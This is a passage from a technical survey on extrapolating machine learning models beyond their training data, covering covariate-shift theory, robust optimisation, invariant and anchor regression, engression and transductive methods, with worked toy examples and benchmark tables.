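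After seeing the training data, the modeller gives each candidate for the function f some probability. By Bayes' rule, test inputs change these probabilities only if the inputs are more likely under some candidates than under others. If the modeller considers f and the input distributions independent, the test inputs are equally likely under every candidate, so the probabilities do not change.

In that case, the earlier argument about x² and its rivals still holds. When the test inputs lie in [3, 4], every method has a large error on at least one of these functions, whether the modeller has no unlabelled test inputs or a million.

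Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved results of this form for two-class problems in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. The learner can draw as many labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs as it needs. They asked which of three assumptions are enough for success: covariate shift, a small distance between the input distributions, and a small joint error (some classifier in the chosen class does well on both distributions).

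In the first construction, the training inputs are the odd thousandths between 0 and 1 (0.001, 0.003 and so on) and the test inputs are the even thousandths. Any interval contains almost the same share of each set, so the theory's measure of the distance between them is close to zero. All training labels are 0. The test labels are either all 0 or all 1, and covariate shift holds in both cases because no point belongs to both sets. A classifier's test error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

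The second construction has covariate shift and a small joint error. Training inputs cover [0, 1], and their label is 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and 1 elsewhere. All test inputs lie above 0.99, interleaved with the training inputs there as before, and their labels are either all 1 or all 0. The learner can use only threshold rules, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it.

- If the test labels are all 1, a cut-off at 1 makes no test errors and gets 2% of training cases wrong.
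- If they are all 0, a cut-off at 0.97 makes no test errors and gets 1% of training cases wrong.

A good rule exists in both cases, but the learner cannot tell which rule is good. Importance weighting that matches the inputs on each interval concentrates on the training points above 0.99, which have label 1, so it puts the cut-off at 1. An unweighted fit puts the cut-off at 0.97. Each method has a test error of 0% in one case and 100% in the other.

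Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate-shift assumption cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. When both of those hold, the bound described earlier guarantees success without assuming covariate shift.

These theorems are less discouraging for regression than they seem, at least between training points. In the first construction, the label can flip between points 0.001 apart. A regression function with a slope of at most L can change by only 0.001L over that distance, so the outputs at neighbouring training points nearly determine the values between them.

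The constructions also use training and test supports that do not overlap. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving the test points a very small probability in the training distribution would restore overlap without changing anything important. If that probability is one in a million, a training set of 1,000 cases has about a 0.1% chance of containing any such point. A far larger sample would contain enough of them, so this change turns the problem into weak extrapolation.

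Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume more favourable conditions: covariate shift, a very strong relationship between the two input distributions, and a small class that contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution. The total number of samples a learner needs still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. One reason is that training and test inputs rarely match when the set is large. With 1,000 training and 1,000 test inputs drawn uniformly at random from a billion possibilities, the expected number of matching pairs is 0.001, so the covariate-shift assumption almost never constrains a test label directly.

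Their paper also contains the best formal case for collecting test inputs. They prove that, in some settings, most of the large sample can be unlabelled test inputs, and the number of labelled cases needed falls back to what an ordinary learning problem would require.

### When the inputs and the function are linked

If the same hidden cause affects both where the inputs lie and how the output depends on them, test inputs do carry information about the function. Storkey and Sugiyama build a regression model on this idea in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*.

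One covariate-shift method assumes that each case comes from one of several sources, each of which produces a cluster of inputs. Some sources can occur in both the training and the test data, and their outputs follow a function f₁. The others occur only in the training data, and their outputs follow a second function, f₂. The test inputs show where the clusters from the first group of sources lie, which helps to identify the training cases that came from those sources.

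The fitting algorithm alternates between two steps. It estimates the probability that each training case came from the first group, given its input and output. It then refits f₁ by least squares, weighted by these probabilities, and updates the clusters using both training and test inputs. Predictions for test inputs come from f₁ alone.

Importance weighting is a special case in which the probabilities are proportional to p_te(x)/p_tr(x). This happens when both input densities are known, the first group has a single source, and the noise is so large that the outputs don't help to tell the groups apart.

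Storkey and Sugiyama tried the method on 100 simulated data sets, each with 200 training and 200 test points from clusters that followed two different straight lines. Its average test error was 0.61, compared with 0.80 for importance weighting and 0.88 for a similar mixture model that ignored the shift. The method beat importance weighting on 77 of the data sets. These data matched its assumptions, so the comparison favours it. On real data, the method again did best overall at predicting the fuel consumption of cars from two places of origin after training on cars from a third.

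The model does not require overlap, so either density can be zero where the other is positive. But the mix of sources at a given x can change between training and test, which changes the distribution of the output given the input, so this is not covariate shift as defined here. Storkey and Sugiyama agree that under strict covariate shift the change in inputs has no effect on modelling the output given the input. The predictions also depend on the form of f₁. If the only training cases from the first group lie on [0, 2] and the test inputs lie on [3, 4], a straight line and a quadratic will still give different predictions there.

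In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2026) treat such links in general. They replace the worst case with an average over a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of training distribution, test distribution and true classifier. They measure difficulty by the uncertainty about the test labels that remains after the learner has seen both samples, and they prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error.

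The same reasoning applies to the toy problem. If x² and its rival are equally likely under every test distribution, they remain equally likely after any number of test inputs. If the prior instead allows inputs on [3, 4] only when x² is the true function, a single input in that range shows that x² is true. All the information about which function is true then comes from the prior.

Test inputs can also tell a modeller where to be cautious. Ryan and Culp (2015), in *On Semi-Supervised Linear Regression in Covariate Shift Problems*, fit a linear model that trades accuracy on the training data against keeping its predictions at the test inputs close to zero. (They first centre the outputs, so zero is the training average.) In its simplest form, the method minimises

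Σ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)² + Σ (β·x′ⱼ)²

where β is the list of coefficients, the first sum covers the training data and the second covers the test inputs.

Suppose two inputs are always equal in training and always opposite in the test data, and the output is 6 at (1, 1). The coefficients (3, 3), (6, 0) and (0, 6) all fit. At the test input (1, −1), they predict 0, 6 and −6. The method chooses (3, 3) because those coefficients predict 0. Ryan and Culp call true coefficients "lucky" when they make the test outputs small and "unlucky" when they make them large. Their method can reduce the error substantially in lucky cases, even when the test inputs are far from the training data. Beyond the training data, the method relies on the assumption that the test outputs are modest, and it uses the test inputs only to determine where that assumption applies.

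### A known test region, or a single test input

Covariate-shift methods need knowledge of the test distribution, which usually comes from a sample of test inputs. A modeller without a sample may still know where the test inputs will be. For example, a laboratory may have already fixed the doses it will test next, or an engineer may know the range of speeds at which a machine will run. A modeller who knows that the test inputs will be uniform on [1, 2] can calculate the weights directly or generate as many artificial test inputs as a method requires.

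Knowing only the region where test inputs will fall is not quite enough for weighting, because inputs concentrated near 1 need different weights from inputs concentrated near 2. It can be enough for an error bound if the function is known to be very smooth, as in the work of Adcock and colleagues. Knowing the region also doesn't fix missing overlap between training and test inputs. For example, a user who wants a prediction at x = 4 already knows the test input but still has no training data near it.

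A related objection is that every request for a prediction supplies an unlabelled test input, so a system that waits for the request before fitting its model always has a test sample of one. This can work very well inside the support. For a request at x = 1.5, the system can fit a line to only the training points between 1.4 and 1.6. Its prediction is then off by 0.003, compared with 0.083 for the line fitted to all the data. This standard method, local regression, solves the problem of missing information separately for each input.

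At x = 4 there are no nearby training points to select. Once the input arrives, the system knows where to predict but has no more information about the correct output, 16, than it had before.

Kong and colleagues nevertheless prove that a single input outside the training support can be enough to identify the correct answer. They assume that two sets of hidden variables, c and s, generate each input x, and that the output depends only on c. For the new input, s may lie outside its training support, but c must lie inside. In a photograph of a cow, c might describe the animal and s the background. A photograph of a cow on the moon is outside the training support because of its background, but the cow resembles those in the training photographs.

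If the model can recover c from x, the training data already support the prediction. Kong and colleagues give two sets of conditions for this.

In the first, s can affect every part of the input, as a change of camera angle does. Here c can take only finitely many values, each of which produces its own surface of possible inputs as s varies. The new s must be close enough to its training support that the surfaces cannot be confused:

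distance of s from its training support ≤ D / 2J

D is the smallest distance between the correct surface and any other surface at the edge of the training support. J is a limit on how fast the input changes with the hidden variables. If D = 6 and J = 1, s can be up to 3 units outside its support. The method accounts for the new input using a familiar value of c and the smallest possible departure of s from its support.

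In the second set of conditions, s affects only some parts of the input, and the unaffected parts are enough to determine c. The unaffected parts must also depend on one another in a way that lets the model identify them. There is then no limit on how far s can move. Both sets of conditions require that different hidden values never produce the same input and that the model reproduces the training distribution exactly.

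The experiments used two classes, 10,000 training points and one new input per run, with 50 runs for each setting. When s affected every part of the input, the method classified 69% to 78% of the new inputs correctly, depending on the distance, compared with 45% to 59% for a model trained only on the training data. When s affected only some parts, the method classified 70% to 76% correctly and the other model 52% to 56%. An existing adaptation method designed for larger test samples did no better than guessing. The improvement is large, but accuracy in practice is well short of the exact recovery guaranteed by the theorems.

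Kong and colleagues also added noise to part of each image in a set of small photographs and adapted a classifier with the existing method TENT. The error rose steeply with the strength of the noise when the noisy area was large, but stayed almost constant when it was small. These results fit the two sets of conditions.

Suppose the training data follow y = x₁², with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the new input is (x₁, x₂) = (1.5, 50). If the output depends only on x₁, the answer is 2.25. The function x₁² + max(0, x₂ − 1) fits the training data equally well but gives 51.25. We can see from the new input that x₂ is outside its training range, but we can rule out the second function only by assuming that x₂ doesn't affect the output.

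Kong and colleagues state that extrapolation in their setting is impossible if the output depends on s. In the toy problem, the variable that leaves its support determines the output, so their result does not apply to x = 4.

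## Do domain generalisation and worst-case training reach beyond the training range?

Unlike covariate-shift methods, domain generalisation and worst-case training need no test inputs. Worst-case training considers a set of candidate test distributions and fits a model that does well on the worst of them. Domain generalisation usually relies on training data from several environments, such as hospitals or years, and looks for patterns that hold in all of them. Both can protect against real shifts, but neither determines the output at x = 4 in the toy problem without an assumption about the function's shape there.

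### Worst-case training by reweighting

The standard form of worst-case training is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For regression, the problem is

min over f̂ of [ max over P in 𝒫 of E_P (f̂(x) − y)² ]

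where 𝒫, the ambiguity set, usually contains every distribution within some radius of the training distribution.

Two common measures of distance use the importance weight w(x), here the candidate density divided by the training density. The Kullback–Leibler distance is the average of log w over the candidate distribution, and the chi-squared distance is the average of (w − 1)² over the training distribution. Both are infinite if the candidate gives any probability to a region where the training density is zero. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that sets based on such distances therefore exclude these candidates, whatever the radius. If the set is centred on the observed sample, it contains only reweighted versions of the training cases.

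In the toy problem, test inputs uniform on [1, 2] have a chi-squared distance of 1 from the training inputs, so a set of radius 1 includes them. Test inputs on [3, 5] are infinitely far away. With a radius of zero, the best straight line is the usual 2x − 2/3. As the radius grows, the best line approaches 2x − 1/2, which has the smallest maximum error on [0, 2]. At x = 4, the two lines give 7.3 and 7.5. If the model class contains both x² and its rival g, both have zero error under every distribution in the set, so worst-case training cannot choose between them.

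This kind of DRO is useful when the modeller doesn't know where in the training support the test inputs will be concentrated, but it doesn't help with test inputs that fall outside that support.

### Worst-case training by moving the data

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Shifting the training inputs from [0, 2] to [2, 4] moves them a distance of 2, so a Wasserstein set can include distributions with inputs outside the training support. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) calls this the crucial advantage of the Wasserstein distance, and Pfister and Bühlmann say Wasserstein methods are an exception to the usual assumption that supports overlap.

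The difficulty is that a moved input also needs an output. One option is to keep the old one, so that the training point (2, 4) can become (4, 4), although the true output at x = 4 is 16. For a straight line with slope b, the worst case then has a simple form. If the root-mean-square movement is at most δ, the largest mean squared error is

(r + δ|b|)²

where r is the line's root-mean-square training error. Moving an input by some amount changes the prediction by b times that amount, and the worst case moves every point in the direction that increases its existing error. The method therefore penalises steep lines. In the toy problem, the best line is completely flat, at 4/3, once δ exceeds about 0.56. A set wide enough to include inputs on [2, 4] needs δ = 2, so it gives a prediction of 1.3 at x = 4, which is worse than the 7.3 from ordinary least squares.

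In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) derive a similar penalty for random measurement errors in the inputs. Errors with variance γ add γb² to the squared error, which is the ridge regression penalty.

If the outputs can also vary, a large enough set of distributions includes the true one on [2, 4], where y = x². In the toy problem, the set needs a radius of about 8.6, with distance measured in the plane of x and y. But a set that large also includes many distributions with very different outputs, and the line that minimises the worst-case error over all of them predicts only about 1.5 at x = 4, where the true value is 16.

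When a Wasserstein set has a very large radius, the training data stop mattering. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that the set eventually allows all the probability to sit on any single point of a region the user specifies. If that region has inputs in [0, 4] and outputs in [0, 16], the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 8 at every x. Wasserstein sets include distributions with points outside the training support, but the result there depends on how the modeller lets the outputs, and therefore the loss, change as the inputs move.

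### Looking for relations that hold in every environment

Worst-case training minimises a model's largest error across several training environments. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two models, one with an error of 0.3 in every environment and the other with an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. Plain training on the pooled data picks the second model because its average error is 0.25, while worst-case training picks the first. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) applies the worst-case criterion to random forests.

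Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that, under technical conditions, the solution of such a worst-case problem is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the environments' errors. It is therefore another form of reweighting. Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a relation that is the same in every environment. They illustrate it with two inputs, one a cause of the output and the other an effect:

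x₁ = noise with variance σ²

y = x₁ + noise with variance σ²

x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, because x₂ is almost a copy of y. A regression on x₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. If someone sets x₂ to a million in a new environment, the regression on both inputs predicts more than 900,000, while the prediction from x₁ alone does not change.

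IRM trains a representation of the inputs for which the same final layer is optimal in every environment. In the practical version, the representation Φ(x) is itself the prediction, and training minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the mean squared error in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when rescaling the predictions slightly would not reduce the error in any environment.

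For squared error, exact invariance means that any two environments have the same average output given Φ(x), at every value of Φ(x) that both can produce. Suppose one environment in the toy problem has inputs on [0, 1] and the other on [1, 2]. Both x² and g then have zero error and zero penalty in each environment, so no choice of λ favours the correct function. The two functions are equal in both environments, so having more than one environment doesn't help IRM choose between them, as Aguilar and colleagues say it should. A third environment on [3, 5] would separate x² from g, but only because it would bring x = 4 inside the support.

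Arjovsky and colleagues say that IRM gains "extrapolation powers" because, in their example, its solution works for every σ², while worst-case training works only for values between those seen in training. However, x₁ is normally distributed, so its support already includes every real number, and the linear model applies the same coefficient everywhere. Their guarantee covers only linear models, and they could not extend it to nonlinear ones.

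*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows further limits of IRM in classification. In the paper's linear setting, IRM recovers the right classifier only if the training environments outnumber the features whose relation to the label varies. In the nonlinear setting, a classifier can nearly minimise the IRM objective and almost match the ideal classifier in the training environments, yet behave like a plainly trained classifier in an environment far enough from them.

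### Anchor regression and shifts of limited size

Anchor regression protects against shifts up to a chosen size. The anchor is a variable, such as the hospital or the year, that may influence the others but that none of them influences. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that all the relations are linear, including those with hidden variables. The method splits each residual into the part that the anchor explains and the part that it doesn't, and minimises

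average of (unexplained part)² + γ × average of (explained part)²

If the anchor is a set of groups, the part of the residual it explains is each group's average. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and larger values penalise models whose average error differs between groups. The main theorem shows that this objective equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts can only go in directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, and their maximum size grows as √γ.

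In one of their examples, the anchor is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a hidden variable h affects both the input and the output:

x = anchor + h + noise

y = x + 2h + noise

Here h and both noise terms have variance 1. In the new environment, a fixed shift replaces the anchor. The table gives the mean squared errors that follow from these equations.

| Method | Coefficient of x | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 10 |
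|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient is the change in y when someone raises x by 1. Predicting with it gives the same error for every shift, but it is the least accurate of the three when there is no shift. Anchor regression is a compromise for moderate shifts.

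A shift of 10 moves x far beyond almost all of its training values, but the causal line still works there because the equations are linear everywhere. Anchor regression can fail when they are not, as the toy problem shows. If the inputs on [0, 1] and [1, 2] form two groups, the least-squares line 2x − 2/3 has an average residual of zero in each, so anchor regression returns this line for every γ of 1 or more. Under their linear model, Rothenhäusler and colleagues treat such agreement with least squares as a sign that the coefficients are causal, but here the line is 8.7 too low at x = 4.

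### When generalisation to new interventions is possible

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend the analysis to nonlinear relations. In their model, y = f(x) + noise, and a hidden variable may affect both x and the noise. An intervention changes how x is generated but doesn't change f. They ask when the training distribution is enough to find a predictor that minimises the worst-case error over a set of interventions.

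The table gives sufficient conditions. For interventions on x itself, they also require that either every intervention preserves how the hidden variable enters x, or at least one makes x independent of the hidden variable.

| What the intervention changes | New inputs inside the support | New inputs outside the support |
|---|---|---|
| x itself | f is identified on the support | the same, and its values on the support determine f everywhere |
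| another variable that affects x | f is identified on the support, and so is that variable's effect on x | the same, and its values on the support determine f everywhere |

The extra condition in the last column is an assumption about the class of functions. Straight lines and quadratics satisfy it, but continuous functions in general do not. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, for this larger class, any predictor's worst-case error can exceed the best possible worst-case error by any amount, even if f is known exactly on the support.

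A limit on the slope gives a weaker guarantee. If the slope is at most K, the new inputs lie within δ of the support, and every intervention removes the hidden variable's influence on x, the excess error is at most 4δ²K². In the toy problem, K = 8 and δ = 2, so the bound is 1,024, the square of 32, which is the width of the earlier range from −12 to 20.

The result also applies to domain generalisation, because an environment can be treated as a category that affects x. A category absent from training may move x outside the support by an unknown amount, which can make generalisation impossible. Pfister and Bühlmann distinguish this from what some researchers call causal extrapolation, which means predicting the effect of an unseen intervention and usually does not require values of f outside the support.

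Christiansen and colleagues' method, NILE, assumes that f continues in a straight line beyond the training range. It uses a variable that affects x but not the hidden variable to remove bias inside the range, then extends the fitted curve along its tangent. For the toy function, this gives about 12 at x = 4. In simulations with 200 training points, NILE did better outside the range than a nonparametric causal method, but the true functions also continued in straight lines. Without hidden confounding, it was indistinguishable from ordinary regression with the same straight-line extension. The causal part of the method only corrects the fit inside the range, so the extrapolation comes from the linearity assumption.

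### Benchmark results

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image-classification data sets. It compared nine algorithms by hiding one environment at a time, a comparison that involved training 45,900 networks. The table gives the average accuracy of five of the algorithms. The last column is for models whose settings were chosen using data from the hidden environment, which would not be available in practice.

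| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on the hidden environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on pooled data | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Worst case over environments | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Deep CORAL (feature alignment) | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| Mixing examples across environments | 67.1% | 69.0% |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. IRM had a large advantage on one data set, Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit predicts its label in a way that changes between environments, but only when settings were chosen on the hidden environment. IRM then scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for plain training. When settings were chosen on the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training scored 52.0%.

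Newer work has not clearly overturned this result. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports first or second place on DomainBed's real-image data sets, but it chose its models using data from the test environment. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes plain training as hard to beat, but proves that it is suboptimal when the relation between inputs and labels changes across environments and a model can use information about the environment.

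One DomainBed data set, Rotated MNIST, comes close to a test of extrapolation. Its digits are rotated by 0° to 75° in steps of 15°, and one angle is held out of training. With plain training, accuracy was about 99% when the held-out angle was between two training angles, but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°, so the error rate was three to four times as high at the ends. All the DomainBed tasks are classification tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about regression. In the regression tests by Eyre and colleagues, feature alignment helped on only one of three tasks, even though it had access to unlabelled test inputs.

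### Mixing training examples

Mixup creates artificial training cases by averaging pairs of real ones:

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

where λ is between 0 and 1. C-Mixup, a version for regression, is more likely to pair cases with similar outputs. This matters for curved functions. In the toy problem, averaging the points at 0 and 2 gives an output of 2 at x = 1, where the correct value is 1. Averaging the points at 1.8 and 2 gives 3.62 at x = 1.9, where the correct value is 3.61.

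The weights λ and 1 − λ are non-negative and sum to one, so every mixed input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs. No mixture of points on [0, 2] can therefore reach x = 4. With several input variables, a mixture can fall outside the support while staying inside the hull. In the earlier drug example, averaging a dose of 0.8 of one drug with a dose of 0.8 of the other gives 0.4 of each, a combination absent from the training data. The mixed output is the average of the two single-drug outputs, which is correct if the effects are linear and additive, but not in general if the drugs interact.

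Other kinds of augmentation can add points outside the hull if the modeller knows how the output changes with the input. Christiansen and colleagues describe rotating or recolouring images, which leaves the label unchanged, as a way to enlarge the support. In the toy problem, a modeller who knew that doubling x always quadruples y could use the training point (2, 4) to add (4, 16).

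## Which assumptions make extrapolation possible?

The rule that doubling x quadruples y makes extrapolation possible because it links outputs outside the training range to outputs inside it. Other assumptions provide similar links through the noise in the outputs, the separate effects of several inputs, the differences between cases, the tails of distributions, or a known formula.

### Noise on the input

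Most regression models assume that noise affects the output:

Y = g(X) + η

where η is the noise. Shen and Meinshausen built engression for the case where noise affects the input before the function is applied:

Y = g(X + η)

For example, a farmer may record the intended dose of fertiliser, X, while the plants receive slightly more or less. The yield then depends on the dose received, X + η.

With output noise, every output recorded at x = 2 is g(2) plus an error, so it carries no information about g(2.4). With input noise, some of the outputs recorded at x = 2 are values of g at points above 2. Suppose the toy problem has input noise that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. For inputs above 0.5, where x + η is never negative and x² is increasing, the modeller can recover g past the edge in three steps:

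1. The noise has a median of zero and g is increasing, so the median output at x is g(x). The medians therefore reveal g up to x = 2.
2. At x = 1, 90% of outputs fall below 1.96. Since g(1.4) = 1.96, the 90th percentile of the noise must be 0.4.
3. At x = 2, 90% of outputs fall below 5.76. The noise has the same distribution there, so g(2.4) = 5.76.

Using the largest noise value instead of the 90th percentile extends this to x = 2.5. The argument requires the whole distribution of outputs at each input, so it doesn't apply to least squares, which estimates only the mean.

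Engression estimates that distribution with a network ĝ(x, ε) that takes a random number ε as a second input. Different draws of ε give different outputs at the same x. Training minimises the energy loss, which is the average of

|Y − ĝ(X, ε)| − ½·|ĝ(X, ε) − ĝ(X, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term alone would push every draw towards the median output, and the second rewards spread. The average is lowest when the network's outputs have the true distribution at every training input. To extrapolate, the network must also have the form g(x + h(ε)) + βx, where training determines the functions g and h and the coefficient β. A prediction is the mean or median of many draws at the new input.

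One theorem assumes that g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable, and that the noise is independent of the input and unbounded in both directions. If two models of this kind have the same output distributions throughout the support, they have the same distributions everywhere, so the extrapolation uncertainty is zero. Under the same assumptions, this uncertainty is infinite for models with output noise.

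Noise in a finite sample is always bounded, so a second theorem is closer to practice. It assumes symmetric noise no larger than η_max, a curved g, and a training support that includes everything up to x_max. With unlimited data, engression then recovers g up to x_max + η_max. More noise therefore allows further extrapolation, and the original toy problem allows none because it has no noise.

Medians are easier to extrapolate than means. In the example with noise up to 0.5, the median at x = 2.5 is known exactly, but the mean there depends on values of g up to x = 3. If the slope of g is at most 8, the remaining uncertainty about the mean is 1, compared with 4 for ordinary regression.

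One simulation, close to the toy problem, used the function x²/2 for positive x, with training inputs uniform on [0, 2] and normal input noise with standard deviation 1. Over 20 repetitions, engression's estimates of the median stayed close to the true curve up to about x = 4, while those of ordinary networks varied widely beyond x = 2.

Shen and Meinshausen compared engression with least-squares regression on air-quality data, predicting nitrogen oxide levels from non-methane hydrocarbon levels. They trained on the quarter of cases with the lowest hydrocarbon levels and tested on the rest, using networks with three to nine layers and ten random starts for each. Engression predicted well for some distance past the training range before its predictions began to diverge. Predictions from least-squares networks of the same design scattered as soon as they left the range, and those from deeper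 networks scattered more.

A larger comparison covered 59 prediction tasks, each with one input, from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. Splitting each data set at five points and training on each side in turn gave 590 tests. The table shows how often each method's squared error outside the training range exceeded that of the best method by a given margin. The three network methods used settings chosen by cross-validation.

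| Method | More than 10% worse | More than 30% worse | More than twice the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Network, absolute error | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Network, squared error | 56% | 41% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 62% | 28% |

These are relative scores, so even the best method may have predicted badly in some tests. For nearly every pair of variables, the tasks also included predicting each variable from the other, and the input-noise model cannot hold exactly in both directions unless the relationship is linear. Engression's success is therefore stronger evidence for the method than for the assumption about noise.

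When the noise is added to the output instead of the input, engression tends to fit a straight line. Shen and Meinshausen proved this for a quadratic function observed at only two input values. Engression models noise as added to the input, so its outputs vary more where the function is steeper. Constant output noise produces the same spread at both inputs, which the model can match only with a constant slope. For x² observed at x = 1 and x = 2, the average outputs are 1 and 4, so the fitted line approaches 3x − 2 and predicts 10 at x = 4, where the true value is 16. An ordinary quadratic fit has no unique prediction there, because infinitely many quadratics pass through two points.

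### Additive effects of separate inputs

Suppose the output is a sum of functions of the separate inputs:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Observations of each input can then determine the output for combinations that never occurred together. In the example of two drugs tested singly, the response to 0.9 of each is

f(0.9, 0.9) = f(0.9, 0) + f(0, 0.9) − f(0, 0)

whatever the shapes of f₁ and f₂.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved a general result of this kind. Each function can be arbitrary and can depend on one input or a group of inputs. The joint distribution may change greatly between training and test, but the distribution of each input or group must change little. The inputs' covariance matrix must also be well-conditioned, which means that their variation in training is not close to zero in any direction.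 This excludes cases where the data cannot separate the effects, such as when two inputs are always equal in training.

Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized". Shen and Meinshausen add that the result concerns average error over a new distribution, not error at a particular point.

Additivity fails when inputs interact. If the response to doses a and b is a + b + ab, single-drug tests give the same data as they would if the response were a + b. At a dose of 0.9 of each drug, the additive model predicts 1.8, but the correct response is 2.61. Even when additivity holds, it does not extend the range of any single input, so it cannot help at x = 4 in the toy problem.

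### Differences from known cases

The transductive method of Netanyahu and colleagues predicts the output at x from an anchor x′, which is a training input, and the difference Δ = x − x′. During training, the network learns to predict the output at one training point from the position of another and the difference between them. For a new x, the method picks an anchor for which Δ resembles a difference between two training inputs. This turns extrapolation in x into prediction for an unseen combination of a familiar anchor and a familiar difference.

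In the toy problem, a prediction at x = 3 could use the anchor 1.5 and the difference 1.5. Both values occur in training, but never together, because their sum is outside the training range. To predict for the new combination, the method assumes that the output is a short sum of products:

f₁(Δ)·g₁(x′) + … + f_p(Δ)·g_p(x′)

The function 2ˣ needs only one product, because 2^(x′ + Δ) = 2^Δ · 2^x′. Its values form a table with a row for each difference Δ and a column for each anchor x′. Training data fill the cells where x′ + Δ is between 0 and 2. With a single product, three corners of any rectangle in the table determine the fourth. The corners (0, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) contain 1, 2.83 and 2.83, so the fourth corner, (1.5, 1.5), where x = 3, must contain 2.83 × 2.83 / 1 ≈ 8, which is 2³.

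The toy function needs three products, since (x′ + Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ². The assumption rules out another function that departs from x² at x = 2, because that function cannot be written as a finite sum of such products.

Netanyahu and colleagues proved that the test error is at most

training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

if the training error is small enough. Here κ measures how well the training pairs cover the known corners, M is a limit on the outputs, and σ is small if some of the products are nearly redundant. The definition makes κ at least 3, so with M = 2σ the multiplier is already about 9,200. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the training error is tiny.

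The method also has limited reach. At x = 4, the only anchor with a familiar difference is x′ = 2, and beyond x = 4 there is none. In experiments, predictions were accurate up to about one training-range width beyond the edge of the range. Within that distance, the method worked well on periodic functions and on a repeating pattern that grew in size, but much less well on polynomials. Polynomials satisfy the assumption in principle because a short sum exists for them, but the network also has to find that sum. If it uses more products than necessary, three corners no longer determine the fourth.

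In a harder test, the models predicted where a robot should grasp bottles, mugs and teapots at orientations, positions and sizes outside the training ranges. The transductive method had an error of 0.018, compared with 0.118 for an ordinary network. A network that received the anchor and the difference but did not use the sum of products had an error of 0.112, so nearly all the gain came from the assumed structure.

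Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, applied the method to materials and molecules. They held out the 5% of cases with the highest values of each property. In one example, the method predicted the stiffness of B₄ReU from an anchor, BiHoPd, that shares no elements with it. The difference between the two resembled the difference between B₄ReTh and BiDyPd, both in the training set. Uranium is close to thorium in the periodic table, and holmium is next to dysprosium.

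The next table compares the method with whichever of three alternatives did best on each measure. Precision is the share of a method's top-ranked candidates that belonged at the top. Mistakes on ordinary cases are counted 19 times because those cases are 19 times as common.

| Property | Mean absolute error, best alternative | Mean absolute error, transductive | Precision, best alternative | Precision, transductive |
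|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus (Materials Project) | 57.8 | 45.8 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Elastic anisotropy (Materials Project) | 60.0 | 59.8 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Band gap (AFLOW) | 1.47 | 1.51 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Thermal conductivity (AFLOW) | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Hydration energy of molecules | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Binding to the enzyme BACE | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The transductive method had the lowest average error on 14 of the 16 properties, though several differences were smaller than the standard errors. Lower error did not always help find the best candidates, as the results for thermal conductivity show. The test cases had extreme outputs, but their inputs may still have been inside the training support.

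The method requires inputs to be represented so that subtracting one from another is meaningful. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* cites evidence that the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar molecules depends more on how they are represented than on the choice of model. Numerical descriptors of whole molecules did best, and Segal and colleagues used this type.

### Regular tails

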